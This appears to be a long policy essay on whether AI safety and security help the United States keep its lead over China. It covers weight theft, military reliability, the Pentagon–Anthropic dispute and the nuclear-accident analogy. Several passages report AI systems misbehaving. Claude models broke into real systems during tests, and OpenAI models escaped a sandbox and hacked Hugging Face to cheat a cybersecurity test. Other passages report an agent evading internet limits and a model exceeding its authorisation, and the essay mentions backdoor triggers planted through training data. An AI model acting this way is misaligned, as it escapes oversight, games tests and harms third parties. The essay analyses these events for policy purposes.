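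Arbel and Tokson describe several other ways that knowledge spreads. Google published the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods. Lohn says that the Chinese government uses recruitment programs and coercion to bring AI researchers to China, and that American policies have driven some foreign talent away.

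A company can keep its methods secret and still show competitors that an approach works. Researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they spent more computing power on each answer. When OpenAI's o1 confirmed this in September 2024, competitors knew where to direct their efforts, and DeepSeek had a comparable model in four months. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often causes its followers to speed up too. They acknowledge that some technologies have stayed hard to copy for decades, notably stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those depend on factories and manufacturing skill that a rival cannot get from reading a paper.

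Their argument explains why the United States cannot easily pull further ahead, but it doesn't show that the lead will disappear. A follower who learns from each American release can stay one release behind indefinitely, which fits the average gap of seven months that Epoch has measured since 2023. Theft of model weights would be worse than ordinary diffusion because it could close the gap at once.

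Securing a model's weights closes only one of these channels, the theft of the weights by a hacker or an employee who leaves for a competitor. It does not stop competitors from distilling the model, reading published research, learning what a departing researcher remembers, or seeing proof that a method works. Weight security may also become more necessary as companies close the other channels. Anthropic expects that tighter checks on customers and better defenses against distillation will make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

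### Does China need to steal?

Krishnan suggests that Chinese progress may not depend on theft at all, in which case better security would do little to slow it. The best-known breaches support him somewhat, because they exposed ideas rather than frontier models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of its designs, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. But the lack of public cases of stolen frontier models is weak evidence, because RAND found that the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of its national-security experts said that most attacks by the leading states never become public.

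Lohn thinks that until recently China had limited reasons to steal American AI. American companies want the most capable system whatever it costs, while Chinese companies offer free models that are good enough for many jobs and cheap to develop. China's government also distrusts American technology. It blocks American AI services and has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Lohn suggests that Beijing may fear losing access in a crisis, or that a foreign model could contain hidden triggers. Researchers have planted such triggers by adding as few as 250 documents to a model's training data.

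He thinks the motives for theft are growing, mainly because the best models now give hackers a real advantage. A stolen model could also help Chinese companies take customers from American ones. Protecting model weights therefore probably matters more in a contest over cyber and military power than in one over worldwide use, where China can compete using models it already gives away.

### The price of security

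RAND says that moving from security level 3 to level 4 would require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a low limit unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers experiment on a model without reading the raw weights would ease the conflict. Anthropic has only recently begun to measure these sacrifices, by running ordinary work in a prototype isolated environment.

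Suppose, purely for illustration, that strict security slowed an American developer's research by 10 percent. The developer would fall behind by 1.2 months a year and lose a seven-month lead in just under six years. A theft of its best model would erase the same lead in a day, so the measures would be worth the delay if they prevented one such theft every six years. This calculation overstates the benefit of security, because the developer would regain part of a lead lost to theft. But it also overstates the harm from slower research, because labs that copy American models would slow down too.

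If security measures slow a company's research, the company bears all of the harm, including falling behind American competitors. It bears only part of the harm from a theft, so companies left alone may well invest too little in security. Lohn considers the security requirements in laws such as California's SB 53 too general. He proposes specific federal standards for companies large enough to afford them, and he wants Congress to require proof of adequate security before it gives developers energy, financing or relief from regulation. Without that security, he argues, Americans would be making sacrifices for technology that China gets for free.

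### The safety problems that remain

Even perfect weight security would leave most safety problems unsolved. A criminal can get a model's help through an ordinary account without stealing the weights, and RAND left such misuse out of its study. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month failure of this kind, which stronger protection for the weights would not have prevented. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Weight security also can't help with open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

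Security does not make a model behave well either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Someone had misconfigured the test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. Better isolation would have prevented that. But in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorized. A useful model often needs such access, so its developer has to rely on alignment and supervision as well as isolation.

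Strict secrecy could make some safety work harder. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, internal models already receive little or no outside scrutiny. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information, but the stricter RAND levels would require it to give fewer people that kind of access.

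## Does more reliable AI make a stronger military?

A military needs AI models that behave as expected and that nobody has stolen. On 24 October 2024, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued that meeting this need would help the United States stay ahead of China. He was presenting Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI at the National Defense University in Washington.

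American companies had the best models, but Sullivan feared that rivals would put theirs to military use sooner. He said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that people who doubt a system is safe and reliable are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. Good tests and clear rules would therefore help the military adopt AI faster. He gave the example of early railroads, where safety standards brought certainty, confidence and compatibility, which let trains run faster.

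He gave no figures for this, and the comparison fits some safety measures better than others. Good brakes let a train driver go faster because the train can stop in time. A rule that forbids a particular use of AI doesn't make faster progress possible in this way, though it may still be wise.

Sullivan's argument also covers two kinds of uncertainty. An officer may not know whether the software works or whether the rules allow its use. The officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* were mostly worried about the second, and said that agencies experiment less when law and policy are unclear. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* adds that government staff fear that breaking a rule they've never heard of would hurt their careers. These concerns support clear rules but not any particular limit, since a permissive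 rule can be as clear as a strict one.

The memorandum directed agencies to hire and buy faster. It also directed the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A companion framework listed prohibited uses, such as removing humans from actions critical to the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Agencies had 180 days to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. According to CSIS, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they impeded critical operations, but had to review every waiver each year. The framework left the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in place.

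The argument that more reliable AI makes a stronger military includes three separate claims: armed forces adopt tested systems sooner, these systems perform better in combat, and they cause fewer accidents and less unintended escalation.

### Trust and adoption

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile-defense system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, recalls in the think tank's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion after the second incident. He calls the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the incidents. This is good evidence for Sullivan, since the Patriot's unreliability led the military to stop using it in the middle of a war.

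Before the accidents, however, uncertainty had not made the Army cautious enough, and crews trusted the Patriot too much. In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

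Experiments also find both kinds of error. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task and offered them advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. Describing the adviser as highly competent also affected how people responded. That fits Sullivan's view that confidence speeds adoption, but a description can raise confidence even if it is false. The participants were members of the public, and trained officers might behave differently.

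Doubts about reliability don't seem to hold the American military back much. It struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to summarize intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike plans, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which CNAS republished. It did this even though language models still invent facts and enemies can manipulate them.

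Scharre blames the military's slow adoption of AI on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a culture that resists change. He thinks it is a fallacy to blame policies or worries about ethics. If he is right, cutting safety rules would not speed adoption much. Greater trust would not either, so his view also weakens Sullivan's first claim.

### Performance in combat

More reliable AI can make a military stronger, because a weapon that works more often is a better weapon, but reliability depends on the conditions of use. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot system engaged all nine missiles and destroyed at least eight. Its automation worked very well against the threat it was designed for, but the same automation was dangerous when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Tests therefore help only if they resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

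In war, an enemy works to change those conditions. CNAS says an enemy could poison the data used to train a model, hide a backdoor in the model, feed it malicious instructions, or plant false information where its sensors will find it. A model that does well in ordinary tests may fail against an opponent who has studied it, so the reliability of military AI depends partly on its security.

Reliability also costs money, and sometimes it is better to buy more weapons that are less reliable. Drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and Ukraine turned to them because they are cheap. Suppose a $100,000 missile hits its target 90 percent of the time and a $10,000 drone hits 30 percent of the time. For the price of one missile, a commander can buy ten drones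 and expect three hits.

That trade is much worse for a model that helps plan a whole campaign, because every unit that uses the model may make the same mistake at the same time, and running more copies doesn't help. The case for reliability is therefore strongest for systems that many people depend on or whose failures kill friendly soldiers and civilians, and weakest for expendable weapons that fail harmlessly.

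Neither Sullivan nor Scharre compares the combat results of well-tested and poorly tested AI. Their claim about performance makes engineering sense, but nobody has yet shown how large an advantage better testing gives.

### Accidents and escalation

The evidence that safeguards prevent accidents is better, though it comes partly from software much simpler than today's models. Scharre compares two cyberweapons. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards kept it from causing collateral damage. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. The comparison shows that a state can build a weapon that does little harm when it escapes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards, because the weapons' makers also had different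 aims.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which five language models played the leaders of eight imaginary countries (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that had not been through safety training chose the most violent actions considerably more often than the others. This difference directly supports the third claim, but the safety-trained models also escalated, so the training of the time was not enough to prevent it.

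Those models date from 2023. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where they played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, and no model gave way or withdrew. A model in a game has less information about the consequences than a president does, and it may respond as if the exercise were fiction. The results are still a reason not to give such a model much influence over a real crisis.

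Human review offers some protection, but Scharre expects it to weaken as AI takes over more of the work, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, because people will be unable to check everything it does and will have to trust it. A cyber agent could also cause an incident directly, without anyone asking it for advice. Claude models have broken into real companies' systems during badly configured tests, and a rival government might mistake a similar intrusion by a military agent for a deliberate attack.

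### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considers delay riskier than imperfect alignment. He stated this view in the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He expected military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future" and ordered the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers", including some in testing and certification.

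There is a serious argument for fielding military AI quickly. Delay also kills people, although its victims are harder to identify than those of a malfunction. If a new model would help a unit find enemy missile launchers, soldiers may die while a committee considers whether to approve it. Waiting can also make a force's AI less reliable, because newer models tend to make fewer mistakes than the ones they replace. Soldiers who use a system find faults that its testers missed, and Hegseth wants their feedback within days. If testing takes a year, the enemy may have abandoned the tactics the system was tested against.

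Sullivan would have agreed with much of this, since he too wanted American forces to deploy AI faster than their rivals. He and Hegseth differ over whether testing slows deployment. A month of testing would use up a modest part of the American lead in models, for which the working figure is seven months. If the military took 60 days to deploy a new model instead of 30, it would still have that model about five months before China had a comparable one. Hegseth's argument is much stronger against purchasing rules that leave soldiers with models several years old.

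His officials also still want evidence that systems work. Project Agincourt is a program to speed up the adoption of robotic weapons. The department will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The officials in charge promise not to declare any system "ready on paper". MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes separate rules that treat code written by AI as unverified and require a human to approve AI-generated changes to any function that affects safety.

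Field trials are good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it is used, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives, approximately,

p = 3 / n

Even 300 trials without a failure show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In a campaign against 13,000 targets, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 130 failures. The calculation also assumes that combat will resemble the trials, and an enemy will try to make it different. Laboratory tests that search for rare failures are therefore worth some delay, especially where one failure could kill many people.

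### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption.

That is a fair account of the priorities, but much of Sullivan's concern with reliability survived. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military and intelligence AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment. It directs agencies to prioritize research on these qualities and to draft standard testing methods within 120 days.

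NSPM-11 forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but it does not repeat the explicit ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. It ordered a governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, which could restore that ban, and told Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 in the same period. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights.

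The largest addition requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A general has good reason to want this, because a supplier that can switch off a weapon is a weak point. But the rule could also slow down a developer that wants to fix a dangerous fault immediately.

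### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By then the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The company said in 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in 2025 it was one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

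Hegseth's January strategy ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

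Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. It said that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them there would endanger American troops as well as civilians. This is the same argument Sullivan makes, but here a supplier was making it to its customer. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights, an objection that would apply even if the models were perfectly reliable.

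The Pentagon also argued from reliability. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials feared people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

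Anthropic and the military could both say they wanted dependable AI. But alignment could not settle their dispute, because they wanted different things from the model. A commander may see a refusal as a malfunction even when Anthropic considers it a working safeguard. Advocates who promise the military more reliable AI need to specify whose instructions it will follow when the developer and the military disagree.

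The courts have split, partly because Hegseth acted under two laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the second law does not require a hostile motive and that the Pentagon's fear of a refusal was reasonable. The court did not decide whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons.

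Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

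The Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two Anthropic describes. Yet officials' concerns about Claude had not stopped the military from using it in the Iran war, even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

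OpenAI's position suggests that the dispute was about more than the content of the limits. The company says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. The exact terms may differ in ways that matter, but the Pentagon seems able to accept similar limits from a supplier that leaves more authority to the government.

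The Pentagon's side has a good democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This argument supports public control over the limits on military uses of AI, but it does not show that there should be no limits. Congress could write them into law, and OpenAI says it backs legislation on the riskiest military uses.

Scharre, writing the day after Hegseth's formal determination, thought both sides were neglecting the more basic problem of how people will keep control of warfare that moves at machine speed. He praised the Pentagon's emphasis on speed but said its methods of checking AI "will need to catch up". The article in Foreign Policy likewise warns that the dangers go beyond autonomous weapons. A planning model that misleads an analyst can cause a disastrous strike even if a human gives the final order, and neither of Anthropic's two limits would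 prevent that.

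## Could an AI disaster at home cost the United States its lead?

An AI disaster could also happen in the United States. A terrorist might use a model to make a biological weapon, or hackers might find flaws in AI-written code and use them to shut down a power grid. Some safety advocates argue that the public's reaction would cause the country to lose its lead over China.

The argument is that an AI accident would turn the public against AI and lead the government to impose harsh restrictions, stalling American development while China's continued. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), which the law and policy site Just Security published in full, compares AI to nuclear power. It says that public backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and that a similar slowdown in AI could let China "leapfrog" the United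 States. The article opposed reported plans to dismantle the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and called for a central system for reporting AI incidents and for response plans that government and industry agree on in advance.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report, Egan, Michaels and Withers make the same argument at greater length. They say that testing models and getting more information from developers could prevent an accident. If one happens anyway, a government that has rehearsed its response is less likely to panic and impose rules that set the industry back for years. They want officials to draft emergency plans, practice them with AI companies, and review serious incidents. They also want a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing is inadequate.

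The argument therefore supports a well-prepared government as well as safer models. It gives little support to strict regulation, since both publications warn against heavy rules. Egan and colleagues point to Europe, whose share of notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2 percent in 2024. They partly blame Europe's accumulated technology laws. The EU's AI Act cannot have caused much of that fall, because it only came into force in August 2024.

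### What happened to nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Just Security's article, statistical analysis associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. The article also says that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after the much deadlier Chernobyl accident in 1986 than before it.

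Researchers disagree about how nuclear accidents affect reactor construction worldwide. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012) examined 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and found that major accidents substantially reduced the chance that a country would build a reactor. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei 2014) examined how much reactor capacity 31 countries started to build each year from 1965 to 2009. It found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide but Three Mile Island did not, although it had a lasting effect in the United States. Advocates should therefore be careful with the 72 percent figure. The American evidence is more useful to them because their argument depends on how an accident affects the country where it happens.

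American utilities began giving up on nuclear power well before the accident. In the second half of 1974 they deferred about half of their nuclear projects because their finances had worsened and they expected less demand for electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) suggests that rising costs and delays helped end new orders by about 1975. A few orders came later, but Parker and Holt (2006), in *Nuclear Power*, a report for Congress, date the last one to 1978 and say that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

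Worldwide construction starts had also fallen significantly from 1977, as Csereklyei notes in an earlier version of *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013). The industry already had too much capacity, high costs and a growing number of opponents before the accident in March 1979, so the accident cannot have caused these problems.

The accident probably made the decline deeper and longer. Csereklyei cites an estimate that utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders after it, and that some abandoned plants that were almost ready. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* goes further and blames the accident for halting the growth of the American reactor fleet. That explanation leaves out the earlier collapse in orders, but a purely economic one has problems too. Csereklyei found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation on reactor construction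 in the 31 countries she studied. Public fear can also raise costs by slowing approval, so the effects of fear and economics are hard to separate.

*Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, attributes the lack of new construction between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and to delays in building earlier plants. It also calls the Three Mile Island accident a major setback. The accident seems to have hit an industry that was already losing customers and made recovery much harder.

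AI is in a very different position from nuclear power, because companies are still rushing to invest in it. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) cites a projection that leading American companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. An industry with that much money and demand may survive an accident better than nuclear power did. But an accident could do far more damage if investors had already started to doubt that they would get their money back.

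### Would public anger stop development?

The public can turn against a technology even when an accident does little physical harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Don’t let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power* (2020) says that about two million people around Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Yet American support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. Some of that fall may have come before the accident. It also didn't help that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident, had come out two weeks before the accident.

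AI starts with much less public support. Egan and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew poll in which twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. They conclude that the industry needs to earn trust. But AI is developing very fast despite widespread distrust, so a further fall in support would not necessarily slow it.

Much of this hostility has nothing to do with accidents. The Washington Times reported in June 2026 that students at two universities had booed remarks about AI. It attributed the mood to fear of losing jobs and of what data centers would cost households, and called the mood a gift to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that the backlash will grow until it overwhelms any permissive policy, unless the government shares the economic gains widely. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would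 not reduce electricity bills or unemployment, so the United States could still get the backlash that advocates fear even if safety measures prevented every disaster.

Governments also respond to public anger in different ways. After Fukushima, Germany moved to close all its reactors. Italy closed its four after Chernobyl. Sweden held a referendum after Three Mile Island and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but then let new plants load fuel and others go ahead. Csereklyei summarizes research that found short-term political interests largely explained the Swedish decision. The United States passed no explicit law against nuclear power, though she notes that governments can discourage a technology just by making approval harder.

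Officials could easily hold up a nuclear power plant. Until 1989 a utility needed one permit to build a plant and a separate license to run it, and Parker and Holt say that some plants waited years for the operating license after construction was complete or nearly complete. California's and New York's laws on frontier models require no such permission. Congress would probably have to create new powers to stop AI companies from training or releasing models, though it might do so quickly after a disaster that killed thousands of people. States and towns could also refuse to approve data centers, which need land and a great deal of electricity.

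Regulation doesn't always hold an industry back after accidents. Egan and colleagues say early airlines asked for federal regulation to persuade people that flying was safe. They credit the Federal Aviation Administration, which was created in 1958 and replaced a fragmented system, with making people more confident and helping the industry expand. They give little evidence of how much of that growth came from regulation, and they admit that aircraft fail in more obvious ways than AI does. But the history of aviation shows that people will keep using a technology after fatal accidents.

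The nuclear comparison also makes it too easy to call any strict response an overreaction. Three Mile Island killed nobody, so a thirty-year halt looks excessive. If AI helped someone kill thousands of people, a long halt might be right even if it helped China. An advocate who claimed that the government had overreacted would have to show that the restrictions did more harm than the accidents they prevented would have done.

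### Would China carry on?

Fuhrmann found that accidents reduced reactor construction most in democracies and in countries that had not previously invested in nuclear energy. China is not a democracy and has already invested heavily in AI, so this finding supports the last step of the argument. Csereklyei found that accidents are most likely to have a lasting effect in the country where they happen, and Klaassen and McDonald describe a gap in public trust between China and the West. Both of these also support that step.

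If American development stopped, Chinese labs would lose the help they get from new American models. They could still catch up by using what they had already learned, but pulling ahead would take longer, because they would have to discover what works for themselves and would have far fewer chips to experiment with. A year-long halt could therefore erase the American lead of about seven months without giving China a large lead. The halt would probably have to last much longer for China to "leapfrog" the United States.

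### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a partial test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNAS says no human directed the attack, which the models carried out to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The models accessed a limited amount of internal data and some passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, fixed the flaws and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until Hugging Face publicly described the attack about a week after it happened.

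This was a serious failure of control but not the kind of disaster advocates have in mind. CNAS called it a "warning shot" and asked for more alignment research, mandatory incident reporting, oversight of unreleased models and more money for CAISI, none of which would have stopped development. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about $88 million.

AI companies did slow down, but by their own choice. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

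OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI suspended most work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

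These pauses don't fit the advocates' chain of events, because development slowed without public anger or new laws. OpenAI could not release GPT-6.1 Astra on time because it did not know how to keep the model within its limits. With better alignment, it could have met its schedule. This may be a better argument for the strong claim than the comparison with nuclear power.

The government's response was mild in the ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Washington did not overreact as advocates had feared. A Senate investigation followed the attack. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI's disclosure. The White House announced a voluntary accord with six technology companies in September, and some executives called for the industry to slow down.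 A disaster with many victims might produce a very different response.

The effect on public opinion is harder to judge. Students were booing AI before July, and people were also worried about jobs and data centers. To measure what the attack changed, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and after it, and ask whether people had heard about it. The attack may have frightened experts more than voters, because it hit the servers of one technology company, Hugging Face, that most voters had no reason to know.

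Chinese developers don't seem to have gained much from the pauses. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI did not stop all its work. Epoch AI's October estimate and Ahmed's November report both still put Chinese models well behind. Neither isolates the effect of the pauses, and the effects of the shelved release could have taken longer to appear, but both suggest that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without China taking the lead.

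### Is a disaster the greatest threat to the lead?

Just Security's article comes close to saying that an AI disaster at home could cost the United States its lead when it calls breaking things "the surest way to put the brakes on progress", but it does not compare a disaster with other threats to American leadership. The Hoover Institution (2026) lists several constraints on the AI race, including a shortage of elite engineers (it puts their number in the hundreds), the difficulty of financing up to $9 trillion of investment over five years, and a growing public backlash against an unregulated race and its data centers. It says regulation is not a constraint in the United States today.

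Judging by the projections Alexander cites, selling advanced chips to China would probably damage the U.S. lead more than most accidents would. The government can choose whether to allow those sales, and their effect is much easier to predict than an accident's. A lack of power could also cost the United States its lead. The same Just Security article calls the shortage of reliable nuclear power a critical bottleneck for AI.

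A disaster is less likely to cost the United States its lead, because every step of the argument has to happen, but the loss could be much larger. The expected loss is

L = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × T

where p₁ is the chance of a disaster, each later p is the chance of the next step if the earlier ones have happened, and T is how much time the United States loses to China.

Nobody knows these probabilities. If, for example, a disaster in the next five years had a 10 percent chance and each of the four later steps had a 50 percent chance, the whole chain would have a 0.6 percent chance. If it set the United States back five years, the expected loss would be about 11 days, and a safety measure that halved the risk of a disaster would reduce that loss by almost six days. That is slightly more than the four and a half days that developers would lose from a 2 percent increase in training costs,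 but much less than a 30-day delay.

The result depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. If it lasted 30 years, as the break in American reactor construction did, halving the risk would save 34 days, enough to justify a 30-day delay. Advocates therefore need to explain why AI development would stop for decades rather than months. The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point because the nuclear industry was already in decline. A measure could still be worth the delay for reasons unrelated to the lead. For example, the main reason to prevent a biological attack is that it would kill people.

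### Small accidents and foreign ones

Some incidents may do more good than harm. The attack on Hugging Face exposed weaknesses that OpenAI had not noticed, and it did fairly little damage. American reactors also ran much better in the decades after Three Mile Island. Parker and Holt report that output rose from about 65 percent of the maximum in the mid-1980s to 89 percent in 2005, mainly because the reactors spent less time out of service. They don't attribute this improvement to the accident, and better management could have achieved much of it anyway. Small incidents help only if companies notice them, report them and fix the cause.

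Safety advocates also disagree about whether a public reaction would be bad. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* notes that the public demanded more regulation after the accident and got it. It suggests that people who work on AI governance should try to influence the media before a similar AI incident so that they can affect policy afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the disaster argument, which treats strict regulation after an accident as a loss for the United States. Advocates who tell Congress that safety rules now will prevent harsher rules later should expect someone to ask whether they really want the harsher rules.

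An AI disaster in China could turn Americans against AI, much as Germany closed its reactors after an accident in Japan. Chinese open-weight models create a more direct risk. If a criminal used one to attack an American city, rules for American developers would have done nothing to stop it. Americans might blame China rather than AI, which could help American companies, but frightened voters might not care who had made the model.

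The United States can still prepare for accidents it cannot prevent. CNAS (2024) advised the government to plan for AI catastrophes abroad and make the country more resilient to them. Egan and colleagues want the government to discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries. They also describe how Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous toxins so that software for checking DNA orders would miss them. Microsoft worked with industry and government on fixes, some of which were still incomplete in November 2025. Better checks would protect Americans from a toxin designed with either country's AI.

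## Do other countries choose AI systems because they trust them?

Safety could also help the United States win customers abroad. Some advocates argue that foreign governments and companies will prefer American AI to Chinese AI if American developers test their systems and make them dependable. They argue that selling these systems abroad will also spread American technical standards.

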